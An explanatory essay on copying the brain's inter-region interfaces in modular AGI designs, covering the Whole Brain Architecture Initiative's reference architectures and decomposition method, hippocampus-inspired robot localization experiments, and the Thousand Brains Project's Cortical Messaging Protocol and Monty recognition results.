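# Copying the brain's interfaces in modular AGI designs, and keeping those designs usable as neuroscience changes

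## Modules, interfaces and what it means to copy the brain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. One approach to building it is to assemble a system from separate parts, give each part a job like that of a brain region, and connect the parts along the routes anatomists have found between those regions. The approach already has working conventions. One is the brain reference architecture, a standard data format that pairs a map of brain wiring with hypotheses about what each part computes. Another is the Cortical Messaging Protocol, a fixed message format for the parts of systems built by a research group called the Thousand Brains Project.

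Copying the brain's connections is a bigger commitment than copying its parts, because engineers can rework one part on its own, but a change in what passes between two parts affects both. Neuroscientists also keep revising their account of what the connections are and what they carry, and each revision may mean rebuilding a design that copies them. Whether the copying is worth that risk depends partly on what the designer copies.

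### Modules and interfaces

A module is a part of a system that does its own job and affects the rest only through its inputs and outputs. An interface is the agreed form, meaning and direction of what passes between two modules. On a smartphone, the map program and the location service are two modules. The location service sends a latitude, a longitude and an estimate of the error in metres, and the map program draws a dot. The service may work out the position from satellites, phone masts or nearby Wi-Fi networks, and the phone's maker can change the method without anyone rewriting the map program. This requires the meaning of the numbers to stay the same as well as their form. If a new version sent the longitude first, the map program would still receive well-formed numbers but would draw the dot in the wrong place.

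Software engineers draw module boundaries with such replacements in mind. They look for a decision that is likely to change, such as how to find the position, and hide it behind an interface they expect to stay the same. Where the boundaries fall matters more than how many there are, because splitting a program into fifty pieces doesn't make it easier to alter if they all rely on the same changeable decision.

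The definition of a modular system in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) fits both brains and machines. Such a system consists of subsystems whose elements connect strongly with one another and weakly with the elements of other subsystems. The modules typically also specialise, exchange little information and work mostly independently. Salatiello's example is the human motor system. Circuits in the spinal cord hold reusable patterns of muscle activation, so the higher centres have far fewer quantities to control. The cerebellum estimates the variables that matter for the movement, the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain) estimate costs, and the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) generates the activity that steers the lower motor centres.

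In machine learning, Salatiello writes a modular model as

$$f(x) = \phi\big(m_1(x), m_2(x), \dots, m_M(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, each $m_i$ is a module and $\phi$ combines their outputs. Often a routing function first selects which modules will run on a given input. The formula shows where the modules meet. It leaves open what their outputs mean, which is half of an interface.

### Structural and functional modularity

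Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compared modularity to beauty in art, which everyone thinks is important but nobody can define. Modularity is hard to define partly because the word covers two properties, how a system's parts are connected and what each part does.

Structural modularity is how much denser the connections are within parts of a network than between them. The usual measure, $Q$, takes the share of connections that fall inside the groups and subtracts the share that would fall there by chance if every node kept its number of connections but the partners were random. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, give the value for two equal groups with complete wiring inside each group and a fraction $p$ of all possible connections between them:

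$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

$Q$ is 0 if every possible cross-connection exists, about 0.41 if one in ten exists, and 0.5, the maximum for two groups, if none exist.

Functional modularity is how far different parts of a network do different jobs. Béna and Goodman break it down using a list that goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A functional module carries out only part of a larger task, responds only to certain kinds of input, and has limited access to information outside itself. Damage to it should leave the other modules working. The natural test is to disable one part and see what the system can no longer do. Neurologists use the same reasoning when they study patients with brain injuries. Béna and Goodman call this possibly the most authoritative method, but warn that experiments with single lesions can mislead about causes. Recordings of which areas are active together are easier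 to get but reveal less about mechanism, because an area's activity can closely track a function without causing it.

One of these two properties can occur without the other. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) points out that separating parts in the architecture does not guarantee them meaningful roles. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that distinct functions emerged in networks that nobody had divided into modules, under a training penalty that favours sparseness. A wiring map of the brain records structure, so a design that copies the map may not reproduce the functions of the parts.

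### What physically connects two brain regions

A nerve cell sends its output down a long fibre, the axon. An interface between two brain regions is a bundle of axons running from particular types of cell in one region to cells in the other. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2025) reviews what anatomists know about these bundles in the cortex. Only some cell types send axons to other cortical areas, and most of those are pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons.

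Each axon carries signals one way. Anatomists sort the connections between areas into feedforward ones, which broadly lead away from the senses, and feedback ones, which lead back. In primates, feedforward axons start in layers 3 and 5 of the cortex's six layers, feedback axons start in layers 2 and 6, and the two kinds come from largely separate populations of cells. Two areas often have both kinds of connection between them, which makes a pair of one-way links with different senders and targets where an engineer would draw a single two-way link.

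A region may also send different signals to different targets. In the mouse's primary visual cortex, the cells that project to one higher visual area and the cells that project to another form separate groups with little local interaction. The cortex also has dedicated output cells for the structures beneath it. Some pyramidal cells in layer 5 send axons below the cortex and others do not. Connections between the two types run only from the cells whose axons stay in the cortex to those whose axons leave it, so the outgoing signal depends on activity that stays inside, but not vice versa.

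Cortical areas mostly do not form a simple sequence in which each area feeds the next. Granier and colleagues cite a measurement that gave the mouse cortex a score of 19%, on a scale from 0%, where the directions of connections are random, to 100%, where they fit a perfect hierarchy. A system built as a neat chain of processing stages therefore copies a simplified version of the cortex.

Such a bundle has limited capacity because it contains a finite number of axons, and each can fire only so many pulses a second. It also has no written message format like the specification that comes with the location service's numbers. The meaning of an electrical pulse depends on which cell fired and on what the receiving cells do in response. A popular hypothesis is that predictions travel between cortical areas in one direction and errors in the other, but Granier and colleagues note that it remains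 unclear how local circuits process the predictions, or whether they compute the errors explicitly at all.

This leaves a translation problem, because each region has its own internal code and must acquire a way to use signals from other regions. Artificial networks mostly avoid this problem through backpropagation, a training procedure that traces an output error back through every connection and adjusts sender and receiver together so that their codes come to match. It seems unlikely that anything similar happens between the cortex and the subcortical structures below it, where the codes also differ most. Cortical activity is a dense pattern over very many cells, while the brainstem, which sustains breathing and heartbeat and houses many reflexes, uses far simpler signals.

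Evolution suggests an answer, though a speculative one. Take an animal whose brain consists of reflexes, such as pulling back when something touches it, and suppose it evolves eyes along with a circuit whose cells respond to visual patterns. The firing of one of those cells has no built-in meaning for the reflex circuit. But the reflex can supply the lesson. Let $x_i$ be the activity of visual cell $i$, let $y$ be 1 when the reflex fires and 0 when it does not, and let $w_i$ be the strength of the connection from the cell to the reflex. The rule

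$$\Delta w_i = \eta\Big(y - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)x_i$$

with a small learning rate $\eta$ strengthens the connections from cells that are active when the reflex fires, until the visual signal predicts the reflex. Only one layer of connections has to change, so the rule needs no information from elsewhere in the brain. If the connections also register which cells were active shortly before the reflex, the animal comes to pull back at the sight of the threat, before the touch.

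On this account, the cortex evolved later and joined the older brain in the same way. Its axons ended on structures that already did this sort of matching, such as the amygdala, which links sensations to fear responses, and the basal ganglia, which learn from reward. Those structures learned what the new patterns predicted, so the cortex could grow without requiring changes to the brainstem or a redesign of everything else beneath it. Nobody has established that this happened, and the account does not clearly explain the role of the cerebellum or long-range planning. If it is roughly right, though, the stable part of a brain interface is the receiving side and its procedure for learning to translate what it receives. A designer who fixes a message format in advance would then be departing from the brain, whether or not doing so is good engineering.

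### What there is to copy

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued in a 1982 book that one can describe any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the representation and algorithm it uses, and its physical realization. A shop till and an abacus both solve the problem of addition, but with different procedures and materials. A designer can copy the brain at any of these levels. An interface spans the last two levels, because its axons are part of the physical realization and the code they carry is part of the representation.

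From coarse to fine, a designer could take over:

1. The list of regions. The system gets a hippocampus module for long-term memory, a basal ganglia module for learning from reward and so on, with whatever connections turn out to work.
2. The connections between regions. Two modules exchange signals only where anatomists have found axons between the corresponding regions, and only in the same direction.
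3. The meaning of the signals. If feedback axons carry predictions, the corresponding link carries predictions too.
4. The routes of learning signals. Each module might learn from what is available locally, or from a reward signal that reaches many modules at once, instead of from an error traced back through the entire system.
5. Cell-level detail. Granier and colleagues outline how to do this. The modeller defines types of neuron and types of projection, then draws up a few blueprints, each a matrix of which cell types connect to which. The simplest set would have three, for local, feedforward and feedback connections. A further matrix assigns a blueprint to every pair of areas.

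Finer details of the brain are sometimes better established than coarser ones. Anatomists can observe wiring, and have used electron microscopy to reconstruct it in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, but the meaning of a signal always has to be inferred. A designer may therefore have better evidence for which layer an axon starts in than for what it conveys. The anatomical evidence also has gaps. Granier and colleagues' account of feedforward and feedback layers combines data from monkeys and mice, and the studies behind it could not distinguish the types of pyramidal cell in layer 6.

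### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether to build a system from modules is an engineering question, and most of the arguments about it don't depend on facts about the brain. Salatiello appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no single set of built-in assumptions suits every problem, and concludes that designers should build specialised modules instead of one general architecture. If that reasoning is sound, it applies equally to modules with no counterpart in the brain, such as a calculator and a document search that a language model calls on.

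Judging by the designs their makers have published, the leading AI systems of late 2026 are very large neural networks trained as a whole. A learned router sends each piece of text through a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Kimi's open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) and 896 experts, of which 16 are active at a time, according to its launch page (Kimi, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes the same general scheme. Anthropic has not disclosed the architecture of Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!* Salatiello counts experts as modules, but nobody assigns an expert its job or specifies what its output should mean. The brain-inspired proposals try to do both.

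Making a design brain-like is a separate choice from making it modular. The usual standard for being brain-like is biological plausibility, which means that a design agrees with what neuroscience currently holds about the brain. An undivided network of artificial neurons that exchange pulses can meet this standard without being modular. Salatiello argues for looking to the brain because it is efficient. By the estimates he cites, training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times what a human brain uses in its first 18 years. The comparison shows that a learner can use far less energy, but not which of the brain's many features make that possible. Salatiello also suggests that, because good modules are hard to design, the brain may help to show which functions they should specialise in. That is a reason to copy the brain's list of regions, but copying the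 connections between them needs a separate argument.

A designer who wants a brain-like system must still decide whether to copy the brain inside the modules or at the interfaces between them. An ordinary deep network could sit inside a module labelled "hippocampus" and exchange only the signals that the hippocampus exchanges with its neighbours. Modules full of realistic neurons could also pass each other plain data records that no brain contains. One argument for copying the interfaces is that evolution had to keep the whole animal working while it added and enlarged regions, so the connections that survived may be ones that tolerate change on either side. One argument against is that brains had to save resources in ways that computers do not. Béna and Goodman review evidence that brain networks come close to the minimum total length of wiring, apart from some long-range connections. The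 link between two regions may be narrow because that helps the computation, or only because axons take up space and use energy, and the wiring diagram looks the same in either case.

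## Turning brain anatomy into a software specification

A brain wiring diagram shows which cells connect to which, but a programmer also needs to know what each part should compute and what its output means. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese research organisation, has worked since 2015 to supply that information in a standard form, as Yamakawa describes in *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021). People trained in neuroscience write a brain reference architecture (BRA), and software developers build from it without having to read the anatomical literature. The anatomical half of a BRA is the brain information flow (BIF), a directed graph of circuits and their connections. The functional half is the hypothetical component diagram (HCD), a software diagram in which the designer assigns a computation to each circuit.

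### From cells to a graph

In Yamakawa's view, a list of large organs such as the neocortex and the hippocampus constrains a design too little to reproduce what brains do, while a model of the chemistry inside each cell would take too many resources to build and run. The finest unit in a BIF, the uniform circuit, lies between these two levels of detail. It is a population of nearly identical neurons in one brain region.

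The smallest unit passed across a software interface is an argument, a variable that must have the same meaning for the sending and receiving components. A neuron can biochemically identify the cell type of an incoming axon, but Yamakawa assumes that it cannot distinguish between axons of the same type. Under this assumption, the cells of one type in one place can together represent one argument, which in software is a list of numbers.

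The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) calls this link between cell type and meaning a hypothesis. It might fail in places like the mouse's primary visual cortex, where separate groups of output cells send signals to different targets. If two such groups belong to one cell type, a designer who follows the rule gives a single meaning to two different signals.

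A node in the BIF can be any part of the brain worth naming, from one uniform circuit to the whole visual cortex, or a loop through the neocortex and the basal ganglia. Nodes may overlap. An arrow represents a bundle of axons and can start only from a uniform circuit, so the designer has to state which cells in a region produce the signal. The entries also record the animal species, the publications behind the claim, the neurotransmitter and, where known, the numbers of cells and axons. The axon count limits a connection's capacity, so it hints at what the circuits at either end could be computing. The graph does not depend on the task the finished software will perform.

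The HCD depends on the task. For each component, the designer writes down which circuit it stands for, how it turns its inputs into an output, where the output goes and what it means to the rest of the system. The current format also separates what a component must do, what its circuit can do, its interface and its implementation. Every arrow between components must match a connection in the BIF.

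### The basal ganglia as an actor and a critic

Yamakawa illustrates the two halves with the basal ganglia, which many neuroscientists think learn from reward in the manner of an actor-critic algorithm. In such an algorithm, the critic estimates how much reward to expect from the present situation, and the actor scores the available actions and chooses among them. Both learn from one number, the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things have just turned out than the critic expected:

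$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate of the reward to come from situation $s$, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that arrives on the way to the next situation, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the actor took action $a_t$ and $H(s_t, a_t)$ is its score for that action, the two updates are

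$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t \qquad H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \beta\,\delta_t$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learning rates.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 follows one step later. At first the critic predicts no reward, so the juice produces an error of 1, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the value of the light rises to 0.5. The next time, the juice produces an error of only 0.5. The light now produces an error too, which is 0.45 with $\gamma = 0.9$, because the animal has moved from a situation worth about 0 to one worth 0.5. After many repetitions the juice produces no error and the light produces an error of 0.9. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −1. Dopamine cells in monkeys fire in a similar pattern. With training, their bursts shift from the reward to the signal that predicts it, and their firing dips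 when an expected reward doesn't come, although neuroscientists have since revised parts of the dopamine account.

In Yamakawa's BIF, one uniform circuit is the matrix, the larger compartment of the striatum, which is the basal ganglia's main input structure. This circuit becomes a component that calculates the values of actions. Another uniform circuit, a group of midbrain dopamine cells called the substantia nigra pars compacta, becomes a component that calculates the temporal-difference error. The dopamine path out of the midbrain becomes an interface labeled "TD error". Two more uniform circuits map to the remaining components in the same way.

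A developer can build from this formula without knowing what dopamine is. Under the formula, the error calculator must receive the reward and the critic's estimates for the current and previous situations. Each of these inputs needs a route in the BIF, so anatomists can check the diagram and may find it wrong.

The basal ganglia are an easy case, though, because researchers already had the algorithm and could compare it with recordings of dopamine cells. Nobody could have inferred the temporal-difference error from the wiring. Yamakawa argues that such recordings help in only a few places, mainly close to the senses and muscles or where firing tracks something obvious, such as reward or the animal's location. Cells in most circuits respond to mixtures of many things. Wiring data, by contrast, exist for almost the whole brain, at least in rodents.

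### Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition

Software designers routinely break a large function into smaller ones. Yamakawa's Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID) does the same, but also requires the smaller functions to fit the brain's anatomy.

The designer first chooses a region, collects its wiring into a BIF and settles on a top-level function, the job the whole region performs on its inputs. In this step the designer also confirms that some arrangement of components could do that job, for instance because engineers already have an algorithm for it. The second step is to split the function into components in as many ways as possible, each matching the circuits and connections in the BIF. The third is to reject candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, cognitive psychology, evolution or development. The remaining diagrams assign a meaning to each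 connection.

The sparser the wiring, the more it narrows the choice. If a function consists of four operations in a fixed sequence and a region has four circuits, there are 24 ways to assign the operations, one to each circuit. Only one assignment works if the circuits form a one-way chain, but all 24 work if every circuit connects to every other. The initiative's guide advises designers to choose a fairly wide region, because a small one with a simple network is compatible with too many functions.

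Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues, in *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*, applied SCID to the six-layer circuit that recurs throughout the mammalian neocortex. They took the anatomy from seven publications and chose as the top-level function a form of Bayesian inference, in which the circuit estimates a hidden state of the world $x_t$ from noisy observations $o_1, \dots, o_t$:

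$$p(x_t \mid o_{1:t}) \propto p(o_t \mid x_t) \sum_{x_{t-1}} p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})\, p(x_{t-1} \mid o_{1:t-1})$$

The sum predicts the present state from the previous estimate. The factor in front of it weights each possible state by how well it would explain the new observation. In the HCD, layer 4 computes this factor from signals arriving through the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex, and layer 3 contributes the prediction of the next state. One type of cell in layer 5 sends out the combined prediction. Inhibitory cells multiply this prediction by the factor from layer 4 and rescale the result. Another type of layer 5 cell, whose axons run down towards the brainstem and spinal cord, then sends out the final estimate.

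Every link in this diagram matches a known connection, but Yamauchi and colleagues selected only the connections that the computation required and left out others. This makes the anatomy a much weaker constraint, since a designer who may ignore connections can find a four-step chain in almost any dense network. A connection missing from the diagram may be irrelevant to the function, or the diagram may be incomplete, and it's impossible to tell which from the wiring alone. The team has also fitted a second function, decision-making, to the same circuit.

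### Scoring the likeness and building the software

Yamakawa divides biological plausibility into adequacy, which is how well the BRA agrees with neuroscience, and fidelity, which is how well the software agrees with the BRA. A program can therefore have high fidelity even if the BRA is wrong about the brain.

Reviewers judge whether a BRA is adequate before it enters the shared database. Each entry in the BIF needs support from at least one neuroscientific finding, usually from a peer-reviewed article. For an HCD, reviewers ask whether the components together would achieve the region's function. They also check the diagram's consistency with the BIF in its structure, its components' behaviour and how the circuit reaches its goal.

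For fidelity Yamakawa lists four measures:

- how closely the software's structure matches the BIF;
- how closely each component behaves as the HCD requires;
- how well a component's activity reproduces the activity of the real circuit;
- how well the whole system performs.

Developers could also disable a component and compare the result with the effects of a brain injury. Performance is an awkward measure to include, because software can do a task well in ways that no brain does. There is no rule for combining the measures into one score, so the ranking of two programs may depend on which measure a developer prefers.

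The developers first build every component as a stub, a simple stand-in that follows hand-written rules, and connect the stubs into a complete system. They then gradually replace the stubs with learned components, because a trained component often behaves differently from what its designer intended, and a system with several of them quickly becomes hard to control. In the basal ganglia example, a developer could begin with a fixed table of action values and confirm that the error signal reaches the right place before replacing the table with a neural network. If the system stops working, the latest replacement is the likely cause.

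Developers then have to combine software from different projects, because each HCD serves a particular task and general intelligence requires knowledge that carries over between tasks. Two teams working independently may divide their programs so differently that no parts correspond. If both teams worked from the same BIF, the components that represent the same circuit are candidates for merging. Developers can keep the one with higher fidelity or write a new one that combines the strengths of both. Yamakawa calls this merge development, and in 2021 it was still a plan. Merging two components that represent the same circuit may still fail, because networks trained separately can encode the same information in incompatible ways.

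### What the method saves, and what it leaves open

Yamakawa's main argument is that there are far too many ways to combine learning algorithms into a general intelligence to search them all. The brain already has general intelligence, so designs that resemble it should be a better place to look. How much this shortens the search depends on how many designs the anatomy rules out and whether good ones remain. Yamakawa argues that the search would be shorter but doesn't measure by how much.

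A standard format lets neuroscientists describe the anatomy and developers write the software, which is useful because few people can both read the neuroscience literature critically and write large programs. But most developers can't judge whether a brain reference architecture (BRA) is trustworthy, so they depend on the reviewers who admit it to the database.

Those reviewers may accept HCDs that contradict each other, provided that each meets the criteria. The initiative considers this a strength, because current evidence is often not enough to choose between the hypotheses, and choosing early might exclude the right one. According to its guide, a designer who has only one diagram because they considered too few candidates hasn't finished the work. Alternative diagrams also help later, if the preferred one turns out not to fit when someone connects the region to its neighbours.

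But each surviving candidate reduces the saving. Ten regions with three diagrams each allow 59,049 combinations. Many of these would fail, since the meaning one region sends has to match the meaning the next region's diagram requires. Designers won't know how many until they have joined a good number of regions.

The initiative bases its anatomy of the neocortex on humans and other apes, and its anatomy of the regions beneath it mainly on rodents. Yamakawa calls the result chimeric and defends the level of detail on the ground that circuits at this scale seem to play similar roles across species. That may be true of the circuits, but the two kinds of data meet at the boundary between the cortex and everything below it, so a connection across that boundary can have an ape's cortex at one end and a rat's striatum at the other. A designer who wants to copy the brain's interfaces has the least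 direct evidence about these connections, which include the cortical input to the basal ganglia.

If a design needs an output and the whole-brain map contains no uniform circuit to send it, the guide allows the designer to add a temporary one and mark its source as "makeshift". The label identifies the circuit as a guess, but the constraint it places on the design comes from the designer rather than from brain anatomy.

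### A robot that loses its place

In *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*, Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021) used SCID to match the wiring of the hippocampus and its neighbours, known mostly from rodents, to the methods robots use to build maps and locate themselves on them. The brain's circuits contain loops, but the kind of probabilistic model they used cannot. They therefore assigned each connection either to predicting observations or to inferring what caused them, and let a signal that returns around a loop take effect one time step later. They ran no new simulations and relied on existing robot algorithms to show that the design could work.

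Nakashima, Otake and colleagues (2024), in *Hippocampal formation-inspired global self-localization*, built software along these lines and tested it on the kidnapped robot problem, in which someone moves a robot without updating its position estimate, and the software must detect that the estimate is wrong. When rats undergo a comparable change of surroundings, activity in CA3, a subregion of the hippocampus, switches abruptly.

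The software has two modules. The first represents the medial entorhinal cortex, an input region that deals with position on a map. It is a standard localization algorithm that keeps 2,000 guesses about the robot's position and heading and compares them with laser scanner readings. The second represents the lateral entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus. It is a neural network that learns from the robot's camera how the view changes over time. At each step, 75% of the new guesses come from the localization algorithm and 25% from the network.

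Nakashima and colleagues built two models from the same anatomy. Model 1 represents the hippocampus with one main variable that covers CA3, CA1 and the dentate gyrus (another subregion). Model 2 uses one variable for CA3 and the dentate gyrus and another for CA1. They trained the models in two simulated homes, on 365 minutes of exploration in one and 186 in the other, with no kidnapping in the training data. They then compared both models with the localization algorithm alone and with a version of it that spreads out its guesses when the scanner readings stop making sense. The table gives the share of 20 trials in which the robot recovered, meaning that its estimate came at least once within half a metre and 0.1 radians of its true position and heading.

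| Kidnapping episode | Localization alone | With spreading | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1, first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Home 1, second | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Home 2, first | 0% | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Home 2, second | 5% | 65% | 45% | 100% |

Model 2 took between 18 and 36 steps on average to recover, and the others took 100 or more when they recovered at all. In the 14 episodes without kidnapping, Models 1 and 2 each had the lowest error in five, and the algorithm with spreading had the lowest in four. The five episodes in which Model 1 had the lowest error all began at the centre of the home, the position that its starting state happened to represent.

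Models 1 and 2 differ in more than the number of subregions, so the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Nakashima and colleagues' claim that Model 2 succeeded because of the structure of the hippocampus. Model 1 treats the robot's estimated position as an input that drives its internal state forward, so an error in that estimate carries over to the next step. Model 2 treats the position as another observation alongside the camera image, and can infer a position from the current image alone. The two comparison algorithms don't use the camera. Nakashima and colleagues did not test an ordinary network that estimates the robot's position from each image, which might have helped the robot recover its position just as well.

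They also report that some of the 200 units in the CA3 variable kept a constant level of activity wherever the robot was, and they regard this as a match for the sparse activity of real CA3. This is weak evidence, because the network may simply not use the units that never respond to location.

Comparing the two models tells us more about SCID. Both were acceptable interpretations of the anatomy, but one recovered in nearly every trial and the other in almost none. The specification left open the decision that mattered most, and the developers settled it by running the software. They ran it in simulation with a map supplied in advance, and the robot had only to estimate its position, not act on the estimate.

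### Where the roadmap stands

Yamakawa's 2021 roadmap has four milestones: a BIF for almost the whole brain, HCDs that cover almost the whole brain, integrated software with the same coverage, and finally a search for general intelligence among designs that stay up to date with neuroscience.

The first is partly complete. The initiative has a whole-brain BIF, and designers add circuits and connections to it as they need them. In 2024, however, *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa) concluded that the literature contains too much anatomy to enter by hand, so full coverage would require software that extracts it automatically.

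Work on the second milestone has proceeded one brain region at a time, and researchers have only begun to join regions. In January 2025, Taniguchi, Fujii and colleagues published *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of AF24Hippocampus-Amygdala*, which they describe as the first attempt to integrate BRA data. In about four months, they joined a dataset on the hippocampus and spatial cognition to one on the amygdala and learned fear. The amygdala dataset had treated CA1 as a single source of information about context, while the spatial cognition dataset had divided it into a near and a far part. They identified the context circuit with the lower (ventral) part of CA1 and placed the near and far parts inside the upper (dorsal) part. They also found both direct routes between the hippocampus and the amygdala and an indirect one through the lateral entorhinal cortex. The published file contains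 a joint BIF but no joint HCD, so it shows where signals can pass between the two regions but does not specify what they mean.

*A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for turning an HCD into a tested program. Developers can build each uniform circuit either from model neurons that exchange pulses, which is closer to biology, or from a more abstract neural network, which takes less computation to run. The tests cover task performance, agreement with neural activity, agreement with the BRA's structure, and the effects of simulated brain damage. Yamakawa and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has difficulty with large systems.

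The third milestone still looked distant in November 2025, when Taniguchi reviewed the work in the talk *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*. A 2019 prototype had combined modules for perception, language and learning from reward, but its builders had matched them to the brain only roughly, and Taniguchi listed a connection to BRA-driven development as the next step. A navigation system built from the hippocampus and amygdala data, in which emotion would affect a robot's choice of route, was also still to come. Taniguchi also asked how to map large language models, which nobody designed from anatomy, onto a brain reference architecture, a question that was not in the 2021 roadmap. The initiative remained active in 2026, and Yamakawa's notice *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, posted in April, announced a symposium for that summer or autumn.

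## What modules send each other: fixed messages, probabilities and a shared workspace

To turn the joint map of the hippocampus and the amygdala into running software, a developer would still have to decide what the signals contain. Researchers have built working systems in which modules send one fixed kind of message, exchange probabilities about something they all have to identify, or write to a common store that every module can read. These designs differ in what passes between modules, which modules receive it, what stays inside each module, how much of the design is based on the brain, and which parts another developer could replace.

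### A fixed message

The Thousand Brains Project starts from a theory that the neocortex consists of many copies of one circuit, the cortical column, and that each column learns models of entire objects. Neuroscientists dispute this. The project's software, Monty, has sensor modules that turn raw input into messages, learning modules that build models of objects and recognise them, and a motor system that moves the sensors. These components all communicate through the Cortical Messaging Protocol (CMP).

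A CMP message reports features at a pose, which is a location together with an orientation. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, write the message from a sensor at step $t$ as

$$\phi_t = \{x_t, R_t, n_t\}$$

where $x_t$ is a location in three-dimensional space, $R_t$ is the orientation of the small patch of surface found there, and $n_t$ holds optional extras such as colour. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Cortical Messaging Protocol*, the message also carries the sender's identity and a confidence rating. All modules give poses in a common frame, for instance relative to the body, so a receiver can use a location without knowing what kind of sensor measured it.

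Learning modules use the same format for messages to each other and to the motor system. A learning module that has recognised a wheel can send "wheel, at this pose" to another module, which can use it to recognise a car. Learning modules also send each other votes, which are sets of possible objects and poses. A learning module can send the motor system a goal, which is a pose for the sensor to move to. For example, if the leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, the goal is the place where the mug's handle would be. When several goals arrive at once, the motor system acts on the one with the highest confidence.

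Modules never send out their learned models, and they leave sensed features out of their votes. The protocol doesn't cover raw sensor data or motor commands, which can have any format.

In the current software, a learning module stores an object as a set of points, each with a location, an orientation and some features. To recognise something, it keeps a list of hypotheses, each with an object, a rotation, a location on that object and an evidence score. Whenever the sensor moves, the module shifts every hypothesised location by the same movement and compares the new reading with the stored points nearby. A mismatch in surface orientation lowers the score, but a mismatch in colour cannot, because the designers want Monty to recognise things by shape.

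The Thousand Brains Project's *Long-Term Goals and Principles* allows modules' inner workings to be "relatively arbitrary" and to ignore neuroscience, as long as the modules follow the protocol. The project hopes outside companies will build their own modules, so that one for flying drones and one for running a smart home could use the same channels. The project's own modules already leave out grid cells (neurons that track position), the branching inputs of real neurons and other low-level biology. Its *FAQ* says that leaving them out makes the system easier to understand and debug, and that the team will consider adding such parts if they show a clear advantage.

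Monty is therefore designed to be brain-like at the interfaces between modules, while leaving designers free to choose how each module works inside. The project compares CMP messages to the long-range connections of the neocortex and votes to the sideways connections in layer 3. But a bundle of axons has no separate fields for location, identity and confidence. The designers copied a theory of what the signals mean, and that theory conflicts with others. A learning module in Monty passes its inferences upwards. Under the popular hypothesis that prediction errors travel up the cortex, it would pass on only the part of its input that it had failed to predict. If that hypothesis is right, the content of Monty's messages is biologically implausible, though the software will run just as well.

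### Two fingers on a mug

Suppose two fingers, each with its own learning module, touch a mug. Finger A feels a thin curved edge and finger B feels a narrow bar. If module A sent module B only the word "mug", the message would indicate that both fingers might be touching a mug, but not whether the two sensations fit together. So each vote from module A also includes where finger B should be on the object if the hypothesis is right.

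Measure positions on the mug in centimetres from the centre of its base. The rim directly above the handle is at $(4, 0, 10)$ and the outermost part of the handle is at $(7, 0, 5)$. Finger B is 3 cm further out than finger A and 5 cm lower, so the displacement between them is $d = (3, 0, -5)$ in body coordinates. For each hypothesis, module A calculates

$$\hat{x}_B = x_A + R^{-1}d$$

where $x_A$ is the supposed location of finger A on the object and $R$ is the supposed rotation of the object. Applying $R^{-1}$ converts the displacement from the body's coordinates to the object's.

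| Module A's hypothesis | Finger A on the object | Predicted location of finger B | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, handle towards finger B | (4, 0, 10) | (7, 0, 5) | the handle |
| Mug, turned half round | (−4, 0, 10) | (−7, 0, 5) | empty air |
| Glass of the same size | (4, 0, 10) | (7, 0, 5) | empty air |

Module B already has a hypothesis that it is on a mug's handle at $(7, 0, 5)$, and the first vote raises the evidence for it. The other two votes don't match anything finger B could be touching. Module B sends votes to module A in the same way, and both modules can identify the same object and rotation without either finger moving. In Monty, the sender rescales its evidence to between −1 and 1 and sends only its better-supported hypotheses. The receiver then increases the evidence for each of its own hypotheses according to how close it is to the locations in the votes.

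This requires both modules to use the same name for the mug and measure positions on it from the same origin, which the message format doesn't ensure. In the 2025 experiments, training supplied each object's correct name and orientation. Modules that had learned without labels would first have to work out which of their objects match.

### What the Monty experiments tested

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects, shown one at a time. The sensor recorded only a small patch of the surface, in colour and with depth. Monty first examined each object in 14 rotations, then had to name the object and estimate its rotation while moving the sensor over it. Random guessing would name 1.3% of the objects correctly.

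| Test condition | Objects named correctly | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| With sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations and noise, every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The rotation errors cover only the objects that Monty named correctly. For a symmetrical object, the error is measured from the closest equivalent rotation. The last row shows that Monty can recognise most of the objects by shape alone.

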